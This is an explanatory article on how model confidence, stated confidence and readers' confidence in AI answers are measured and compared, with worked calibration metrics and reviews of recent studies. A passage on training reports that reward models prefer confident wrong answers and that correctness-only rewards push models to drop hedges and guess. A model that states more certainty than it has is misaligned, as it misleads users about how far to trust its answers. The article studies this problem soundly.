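# The gap between model confidence and human confidence in AI-assisted decisions, and how to measure it

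## What is being compared, and how confidence is scored

The gap between model confidence and human confidence is the difference between two estimates of the chance that an AI system's answer is correct, one from the system and one from the person reading the answer. Most current work on the subject concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities carry some information about which answers are wrong, but chatbot users normally don't see them and have to judge an answer by its text.

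The mismatch matters because people act on the answers. To decide which answers to accept and which to check, they need to be able to tell how likely each one is to be right, and they can't do that if they find them all equally convincing. Computer scientists and psychologists both work on this problem, but they use the word "confidence" differently. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) attribute part of the disagreement over whether models can recognise the limits of their own knowledge to researchers using different methods to measure different things and calling them all confidence.

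### Five kinds of confidence in one answer

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025), a study of how well language models' confidence matches their accuracy, gives the example of a model that was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The model answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with a confidence score of 93%, but the right answer was Michio Sugeno. Suppose a journalist checking a profile sees the answer and its score on the screen, and vaguely remembers Sugeno collecting the prize. There are now five different confidence figures to consider. Only the 93% comes from the study; the other figures in the last column are invented.

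| Quantity | What it is | How a researcher gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | The probability of being correct, computed from the model's own output probabilities | Reads the probabilities of the answer tokens | 0.40 that "Hinton" is right |
| Stated confidence | The certainty the model expresses to the user, in words or as a number | Asks the model for a number, or grades its wording | 0.93 |
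| Attributed confidence | The person's estimate of how sure the AI is | Asks the person how confident the AI seemed | 0.90 |
| Confidence in the AI | The person's estimate of how likely the AI's answer is to be correct | Asks the person for the probability that the answer is right | 0.30 |
| Self-confidence | The person's estimate of how likely their own answer is to be correct | Asks the person after they have answered | 0.65 that "Sugeno" is right |

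A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal confidence because it generates "93%" the same way it generates the rest of its reply, and nothing forces that figure to match the probabilities it assigned when generating the name "Hinton". In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities of the chosen options. Across individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

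Attributed confidence can differ from stated confidence because people may not believe the figure a model gives. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) measured trust in an AI's predictions and trust in its confidence scores on separate questionnaire scales, so participants could report trusting the predictions but not the scores. Often the model gives no figure, and people still form an impression of its confidence. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch a person or a robot pick one of two images, then use a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how confident that agent had been. The agents did not state their confidence, but participants could judge it from how hard the choice was, whether it looked right, and how long it took.

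Colombatto and Fleming also distinguish attributed confidence from confidence in the AI, because an adviser may be confident in an answer that the observer knows is wrong. The journalist, for example, thinks the AI is very sure and probably mistaken. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked participants about both kinds of confidence for the same AI answers. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and used a slider to complete the sentence "I think the AI is __% confident about its answer". When the AI refused to answer, they rated only its confidence, because there was no answer to rate for accuracy.

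Self-confidence may concern a different answer from the model's. The journalist is rating "Sugeno", not "Hinton", and she is relying on her own memory, so her 0.65 can be higher or lower than the model's internal confidence, its stated confidence and the confidence she attributes to it. Her confidence in the AI limits her self-confidence a little, because at most one of the names can be right and her two probabilities should not add up to more than 1. If she had adopted "Hinton" as her own answer, her self-confidence and her confidence in the AI would have concerned the same claim and should have been equal. In practice, the two can change separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer reduced participants' confidence in their own answers but did not make them agree with the model more often.

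The gap that gives the subject its name is between a model's internal confidence and a person's confidence in the AI. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an invented multiple-choice question. The model's internal confidence in option C is 0.46, but a reader who sees only the question and the model's explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The reader can't see the 0.46, so attributed confidence can miss it too. Stated confidence and confidence in the AI differ whenever the reader has outside knowledge or has learnt to discount what chatbots claim. Errors can also cancel by luck. If a model with an internal confidence of 0.6 states 0.9, and the reader habitually reduces stated confidence by a third, the reader's confidence will also be 0.6.

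### Calibration and discrimination

Judging a source of confidence requires a set of answers. A source that gives 93% to a hundred answers should get about seven of them wrong, so being wrong about "Hinton" at 93% doesn't show that the source is bad. A set of answers can be used to assess two separate properties of the source.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is average confidence above actual accuracy, and underconfidence is average confidence below it. Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever its average level. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the simplest case of calibration without discrimination. A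 model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. A model can also discriminate perfectly without being calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its confidence separates the two perfectly but is far too high for the wrong ones.

Studies in this literature mainly use three scores. For a set of $N$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The same formulas apply whether $c_i$ comes from the model or from a person.

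Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers there that are correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, so bins with more answers count for more. A score of zero is perfect, though the score depends somewhat on how the researcher chooses the bins.

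The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect}} \Bigl[\, I(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(c_i = c_j) \Bigr]$$

$N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them would not change the AUC. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print has no term for ties. This would hardly matter for token probabilities, which are rarely identical, but people like round numbers and so often produce ties.

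The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score needs no bins and rewards honest reporting. If the true chance of being correct is $p$, the expected score for reporting confidence $c$ is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest when $c = p$. Unlike ECE and AUC, the Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination.

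### Ten answers, worked through

In the table's example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. "Model" is the model's internal confidence in each answer, and "Reader" is one person's confidence in the same answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Model | Reader | Reader minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
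| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | yes | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| 7 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| 8 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| 9 | no | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| 10 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

The model uses only two levels of confidence, so its ECE is calculated from two bins of five answers. At 0.9 the model gets four of five right, an accuracy of 0.8, and at 0.3 it gets two of five right, an accuracy of 0.4. It is off by 0.1 in both bins, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The reader gives 0.9 to answers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9, and 0.7 to the other five. Three answers in each bin are right, an accuracy of 0.6, so the errors are 0.3 and 0.1 and the reader's ECE is 0.20.

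The model's average confidence equals its accuracy, 0.6, but its ECE is not zero. The model is overconfident by 0.1 on the answers it rates highly and underconfident by 0.1 on the rest, and these errors cancel in the average. ECE takes the absolute difference within each bin, so the errors don't cancel, but it doesn't show their direction. Steyvers and colleagues point out that a nonzero ECE can reflect a mixture of over- and underconfidence, so it helps to report average confidence minus accuracy as well. That difference is 0 for the model and +0.20 for the reader, who is overconfident in both bins.

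The AUC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones, which makes 24 pairs. The model gives the correct answer higher confidence in 12 pairs (answers 1 to 4 against 8, 9 and 10), lower confidence in 2 (answers 6 and 7 against 5), and equal confidence in the other 10. Counting each tie as half a win, its AUC is 17/24, or 0.71. The reader has 6 wins, 6 losses and 12 ties, for an AUC of 12/24, or 0.50. Without half credit for ties, the model would score 0.50 and the reader 0.25, which would wrongly suggest that the reader tends to be more confident in incorrect answers than in correct ones.

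Confidence scores with an AUC of 0.71 are useful for separating correct answers from wrong ones, but they are far from perfect. Withholding every answer in the model's lower group leaves five answers, one of them wrong. This cuts the error rate from 40% to 20%, but it also removes two of the six correct answers. Withholding the reader's lower group removes three correct answers and leaves the error rate at 40%. Yona and colleagues ran a larger simulation of a well-calibrated model, also with an AUC of 0.71, that was wrong 25% of the time. Lowering its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant losing 52% of its correct ones.

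The Brier score of the model is the average of four terms of 0.01 (answers 1 to 4), one of 0.81 (answer 5), two of 0.49 (answers 6 and 7) and three of 0.09 (answers 8 to 10). The total is 2.10 and the score 0.21. For the reader the terms add up to 2.90, so the score is 0.29. When all the answers in a bin share the same confidence, as they do in this example, the score splits exactly into three parts:

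$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\bar{y}\bigr)^2}_{\text{separation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base rate}}$$

The overall accuracy $\bar{y}$ is 0.6, so the base-rate term is 0.24 for everyone. The model's Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21, and the reader's is 0.05 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.29. The reader scores worse because their calibration is worse and their confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A second reader, who follows the recipe from Yona and colleagues and says 0.6 every time, has an ECE of zero, which is better than the model's, but a Brier score of 0.24, which is worse. Ranking by ECE alone would put this reader above the model, even though the reader's confidence is the same for right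 and wrong answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting ECE, the Brier score and raw confidence together.

### Three meanings of "the gap"

How large is the gap between this model and its first reader? The table supports at least three answers.

The difference between their calibration errors is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, which measures how much further the reader's confidence is from the truth than the model's. The difference between their average confidences is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20, which measures how much more the reader trusts the answers overall than the model's probabilities would support. The average item-by-item difference, ignoring signs, is 0.28, which measures how far apart the two are on a typical answer. It is larger than the difference in averages because the reader is below the model on answers 3 and 4 and above it on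 answers 6 to 10, and these differences partly cancel in the averages.

These quantities can move in different directions. For the reader who always says 0.6, the difference in ECE is −0.10, meaning the human is better calibrated than the model. The difference in average confidence is zero, and the item-by-item difference is 0.30, slightly larger than the first reader's. Replacing the first reader with the second would therefore reverse the gap, close it or widen it, depending on the definition.

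Researchers use more than one of these. In their abstract, Steyvers and colleagues describe the "calibration gap" as the difference between human confidence in the model's answers and the model's actual confidence, which sounds like a difference in averages or item by item. In their introduction they call it a difference in the reliability of the two, and they measure it as human ECE minus model ECE. This is the usual meaning of "calibration gap", and in the example it is 0.10. The "discrimination gap" is the model's AUC minus the human's, here 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21.

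Comparisons between a model's internal and stated confidence run into the same ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues report correlation, distance in value and ECE as separate results. Correlation can be high even when the stated figures are all far too large, and distance can be small merely because both sets of figures fall in the same narrow range, with neither carrying much information about individual answers. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which tests models on clinical questions with missing information, is harder to interpret. It reports an average stated confidence of 0.970 for a LLaMA model, an average internal confidence of 0.280, and a "confidence gap" of 0.814. The two averages differ by 0.69. An average item-by-item difference over the same answers could be at most 0.75, because with stated confidence averaging 0.97, internal confidence can exceed it by no more than 0.03 on average.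 The 0.814 must therefore come from some other formula or some other set of answers. The model's stated confidence is clearly higher than its internal confidence on average, but the 0.814 should not be compared with a gap from another paper.

### From confidence to reliance

Reliance means acting on the AI's answer. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Researchers usually measure reliance by what people do. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), an experiment that predates current chatbots, recorded how often participants chose the AI's prediction as their final one and how often they agreed with it. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliance because it includes people who would have given the same answer unaided.

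Confidence determines reliance only when combined with a rule for accepting answers. Suppose the first reader from the table accepts any answer they rate at 0.8 or higher. They accept answers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9, which include two of the four wrong answers, and reject three of the six right ones, so they both overrely and underrely on the model. If they lower the threshold to 0.5, they accept all ten answers, including the four wrong ones, although their confidence ratings, ECE and AUC stay the same. If they applied the 0.5 threshold to the model's internal confidence instead of their own, they would accept one wrong answer and reject two right ones.

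People who already have an answer of their own often compare their confidence in it with their confidence in the AI's. A person who trusts the AI's answer at 0.6 and their own at 0.8 will keep their own. If the AI is in fact correct 60% of the time and the person only 50%, they will turn down the better answer because they overestimate their own accuracy, even though their confidence in the AI is exactly right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) therefore compares confidence with correctness for both the human and the AI when it looks for the causes of inappropriate reliance.

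## How well models' internal and stated confidence track their accuracy

A model can appear well calibrated or badly overconfident depending partly on how researchers measure its confidence. They have three main methods for measuring internal confidence, and they get stated confidence by asking the model.

### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

Suppose the question about the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award offers four names, with Hinton as option A. Just before the model writes its answer, it might give a probability of 0.48 to "A", 0.20 to "B", 0.08 to "C" and 0.04 to "D", with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words such as "Sure". The researcher divides each letter's probability by the letters' total, 0.80, to get normalised probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The model's answer is Hinton, and its internal confidence is 0.60.

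Researchers can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability the model gives the word "true". This method, called P(True), doesn't need answer letters, so it also works for free-text answers. Although the researcher asks the model a question, the result counts as internal confidence because it comes from the output probabilities.

Researchers without access to a model's probabilities can estimate its internal confidence by asking it the same question many times. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, collected extra responses to each question and had another model check whether they contradicted the original one. Confidence is one minus the share of extra responses that contradict the original. If the original response names Hinton and three of ten extra responses name someone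 else, confidence is 0.7. Under this method, an error that the model repeats every time gets a confidence of 1.

Stated confidence is the easiest to collect, but studies word the request differently. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and told the models that 25 meant guessing among four options. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers, so "somewhat high" became 0.67. The researchers chose this spacing, and the calibration scores for phrases depend on it. Steyvers and Peters still regard asking the model as the true test of its metacognition, because the other methods rely on an outside observer to infer the uncertainty.

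Researchers cannot always measure the internal confidence of closed models. *When Confidence Fails*, the study of clinical questions, reports no internal confidence for GPT-5 because its team could not get token probabilities through OpenAI's interface. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) got no token probabilities for OpenAI's o3 and only those of the five most likely tokens for GPT-4o.

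Even full access would not solve the problem for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Michael and colleagues point out that a phrase like "the answer should be C" in the reasoning distorts the probabilities of the letters that follow. A high probability for "C" then shows mainly that the final letter matches the reasoning, which may be wrong. P(True) also needs token probabilities, so for closed reasoning models, researchers can only sample answers repeatedly, as Liu and Cohan did with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or ask the model how confident it is. Most of the 2026 results for commercial models are therefore about stated confidence.

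### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. This overall gap combines overconfidence and underconfidence, which they separated using their own question set, LifeEval.

A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability that any guess is within that range. Widening the range makes the question easier without changing anything else.

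With a range of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46, so the models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Any confidence signal that only partly follows difficulty will produce it, without vanity or any other motive.

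Whether a model appears overconfident on a benchmark may depend as much on how hard the questions are for it as on how confident it is. On the same logic problems from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, while o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Some of them may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But it found such evidence in only one of 751 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which also had a low ECE (0.040), so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning models' advantage did not carry over to every task. On true-or-false trivia,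 Gemini 2.5 Pro was overconfident by 14 points and GPT-4o, a chat model, by 8.

### What newer models score

ConfidenceBench tests 15 models, most of them newer, three times on each of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter are calculations, a quarter ask for exact words from well-known books, and a quarter ask for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

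The table gives accuracy and Brier scores for some of the models. The last column, calculated from accuracy, shows the Brier score each model would get if its confidence in every answer equaled its overall accuracy.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
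| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a score of 0.1875, which is what random guessing among four options would earn at a constant confidence of 25%. The last five models in the table do worse than that, but this is a misleading standard. Random guessing is wrong so reliably that a low constant confidence scores well, whereas a model that is right about half the time faces much more uncertain outcomes. Against the constant-confidence column, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does clearly worse. Its stated confidence clustered either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and bore little relation to whether it was right.

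The two leading models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence improved on the constant score by a larger margin. The human result is close to both, but it comes from one volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

A second study, *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found a change in how confidence compared with accuracy between 14 models tested in June and five new releases tested in July. Each model saw 198 portraits, one at a time, decided whether each was a real photograph or AI-generated, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The study compares average confidence with balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI-generated portraits equal weight.

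Most of the June models were overconfident. The most overconfident was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 87.5% confidence and 58.3% balanced accuracy, a difference of 29 points. Among the July models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 0.1 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7.

The 0.1 makes GPT-5.6 Sol look slightly better calibrated than it was. Two-thirds of the portraits were AI-generated, so balanced accuracy differs from the share of answers the model got right. Its detection rates imply 180 correct answers out of 198, or 90.9%. If its average confidence of 92.9% covers all 198 answers, it was overconfident by 2 points. Its confidence was 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a bigger difference than for any June model, but it still averaged about 85% on wrong answers. A user who checked only the answers with confidence below 80% would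 probably miss many of the errors.

### The same model on different tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was also close to its accuracy on a very different task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each one to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Sol was right 63% of the time with 64% confidence. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with 67% confidence, and DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with 88% confidence. The texts are deliberately misleading, because the teenager writes the most formally, so these figures can't show how often models make such errors. Discrimination was also poor in five of the six models, whose stated confidence across Lee's versions of the task was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers.

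A model's calibration can change greatly when the task changes. In *When Confidence Fails*, GPT-5 answered 500 medical exam questions with 81% confidence and 83% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence was still 69%. Its good calibration on the original questions, which all included a correct answer, did not predict this overconfidence.

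Psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and chatbots to predict how well they would do on a whole task, and afterwards to estimate how well they had done. The tasks included trivia, predicting American football games and identifying drawings. According to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, both people and chatbots tended to overestimate how well they would do, but only the people corrected their estimates afterwards. In the drawing task, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. On average, it identified fewer than one, then estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

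*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), a poster from the same project, reports a more favourable result for ChatGPT. On football predictions, ChatGPT was well calibrated, Google's Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. For all three, confidence was only weakly related to whether a prediction was correct, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

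These results are consistent with the 2026 studies, which measured confidence in each answer separately. A model can give reasonable confidence for single answers and still be unable to estimate its total score, because estimating the total also requires some record of how the task went. The Carnegie Mellon team tested successive versions of the chatbots over two years, so the result is not specific to one release, but those versions are older than the systems Kim and colleagues tested in July 2026.

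### Stated confidence against internal confidence

Studies disagree about whether a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, and found that stated confidence usually did slightly better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested the same two Llama models and found the reverse. For the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, the expected calibration error was 0.11 for the probabilities of the answer letters and 0.41 for the stated percentages.

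The two studies asked for confidence differently. Michael and colleagues let the models reason first, then asked for probabilities for all the options that summed to 1, and scored the option the model chose. The other study asked about each of the four options separately and didn't require the answers to sum to 100%, so a model could state 80% for all four. Because only a quarter of the options were correct, a general tendency to agree with whatever option is presented counts as severe overconfidence. Michael and colleagues' comparison also favours stated confidence, because the reasoning had already distorted the letter probabilities. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

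The study's main experiment tested whether six open-weight models favour answers presented as their own. The researchers put a candidate answer to a question either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs, by 16 points when measured with P(True), 18 points with stated percentages and 27 points with phrases.

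ECE also rose, by 10, 18 and 26 points. Because three in four of the answers were wrong, higher confidence almost automatically raised ECE, so the shift in confidence is the clearer evidence. The models had not produced the answers they were judging, and the effect might be larger or smaller for answers they had reasoned their way to. Still, the experiment suggests that a simple remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it, and then ask the model for its confidence.

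One question set in Michael and colleagues' study may involve the same effect. They told models that they had already given a certain answer and asked how confident they were in it. About 52% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 reported an average confidence of 96%, while o3 reported 54%. The study didn't test the same answers credited to someone else, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, but it does show that some models can doubt an answer labelled as their own.

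*When Confidence Fails* reports a "confidence gap" of 0.814 for LLaMA, which is the model's stated confidence (0.970) minus its accuracy (0.156). The calculation doesn't use internal confidence. When a model picks the most likely of four options, that option's normalised probability must be at least 0.25, so LLaMA's average internal confidence of 0.280 means that it gave the options almost equal probabilities and was close to guessing, despite stating 97% confidence.

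Internal confidence is sometimes higher than stated confidence. In the same experiment, GPT-4o's internal confidence averaged 0.883 and its stated confidence 0.863, both far above its accuracy of 0.382. Michael and colleagues also found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence.

Part of the mismatch may arise because models copy people's habit of giving probabilities as round numbers. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' stated figures were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of their token probabilities. A model with this habit will tend to write "90%" whether its internal confidence is 0.86 or 0.93.

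### Whether hedges follow internal confidence

Models express certainty in words more often than in numbers. Researchers score this wording for decisiveness, which is how sure it would sound to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes the scores for hedges such as "possibly" from psycholinguistic research on how people interpret them. Researchers then compare the decisiveness of each claim with the model's internal confidence in it, which they usually estimate by repeated sampling.

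One common score for how closely a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence is 1 minus the average difference between them, with every level of internal confidence counting equally. A model that states every claim without hedging scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues found that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Even a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its internal confidence, because a model that expressed exactly 0.5 confidence in every claim would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75.

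This score assumes that models use hedges as people do. A model might instead use them consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" only when its internal confidence is 0.9. That would confuse readers at first, but they could learn it. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models for this kind of consistency. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

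The codes were moderately accurate within one set of questions, where predictions missed by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, but on a different set they missed by 0.12 to 0.29. Average internal confidence was also similar across hedges, so replacing "perhaps" with "probably" usually signalled little change in confidence. For most models, the ranking of expressions was fairly stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from sentences without any hedge. For the largest Qwen3 model in the study, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them.

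A reader of these models' answers would therefore learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it is. Even the presence of a hedge may be less informative in ordinary use, because Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain.

### How training affects confidence

Developers first train a chatbot's base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six models before and after this further training, using the probabilities they assigned to answer letters on exam questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. *Calibration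 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the same pattern of better accuracy and worse calibration.

A likely reason is that RLHF rewards something different from the base model's training. A base model is penalised in training when it puts too much probability on a wrong next word. RLHF usually scores answers with a separate reward model, which is trained on human preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models gave direct answers higher scores whether or not they were correct, and frequently scored a wrong answer above a right one that expressed uncertainty. Training on such scores rewards a chatbot for dropping its hedges even when its internal confidence is low.

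This bias seems correctable. The researchers altered the reward models' internal processing to remove the preference for confident wording. The altered models increasingly favoured uncertainty in wrong answers and still favoured directness in right ones. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how much better calibrated a chatbot trained with the altered versions would be.

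Models can still become overconfident when training rewards correct answers instead of popular ones. If a right answer earns the same reward at 60% confidence as at 99%, training doesn't encourage the model to report 60% when that is accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with a range of reward schemes, and rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that many benchmarks create a similar incentive by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

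However, further training does not have to make calibration worse. The reasoning models in LifeEval and the July models in the portrait study had also gone through it, and several of them were well calibrated on those tasks. Better rewards or longer reasoning before the answer could explain this. ffrench-Constant and colleagues provide some evidence on reasoning from running GPT-5 at three levels of effort. The Brier score was worst at the lowest level (0.141), and was 0.117 at the medium level and 0.121 at the highest, but repeated runs varied by about as much as the levels differed. The portrait study can't show what improved the July models' confidence because it has no comparison between versions with and without the later training.

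## The Irvine experiments: readers' confidence in answers against the model's own

Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence in them, to measure how much information about that confidence readers lose when they see only the model's text.

They reported the work in two versions. The first, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), had 240 participants and used two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2. The final version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, had 301 participants and added a GPT-4o model. The team collected GPT-3.5's answers in 2023 and PaLM2's in January 2024. All three models are now old, and OpenAI and Google have replaced these two several times.

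### What the participants saw

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 each answered all 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers calculated internal confidence from the normalised probabilities of the four answer letters. For each model they then picked 350 questions, 35 from each of ten topics, and spread them as evenly as possible across four bands of internal confidence, from 0.2–0.4 up to 0.8–1.0. GPT-4o answered short trivia questions without answer options, and the researchers picked 336 of them in a similar way.

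Next they told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain why. Participants each saw 40 questions with the model's explanations. For each question, they first estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct, then answered the question themselves with the explanation in view. The participants were native English speakers living in the United States, and in the first version they earned a flat $8.

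One chemistry question asks which of four compounds has the wrong name. GPT-3.5 chose option B, which gives Fe(NO3)3 the name iron(III) nitrate. Its explanation gave the correct name as "iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate". But iron(III) nitrate is the name in option B, so the explanation is a reason to reject the answer. Participants could have noticed this without knowing chemistry, but only if they compared the explanation with the option word by word.

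The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. Untrained people recruited online get about 35% of similar questions right, compared with 25% by guessing. Most participants therefore had to rely on the AI's explanation, so their ratings measure confidence in the AI. The abstract of the paper's first version also claims that readers overestimate the model's own confidence, but participants never rated how sure they thought the model was.

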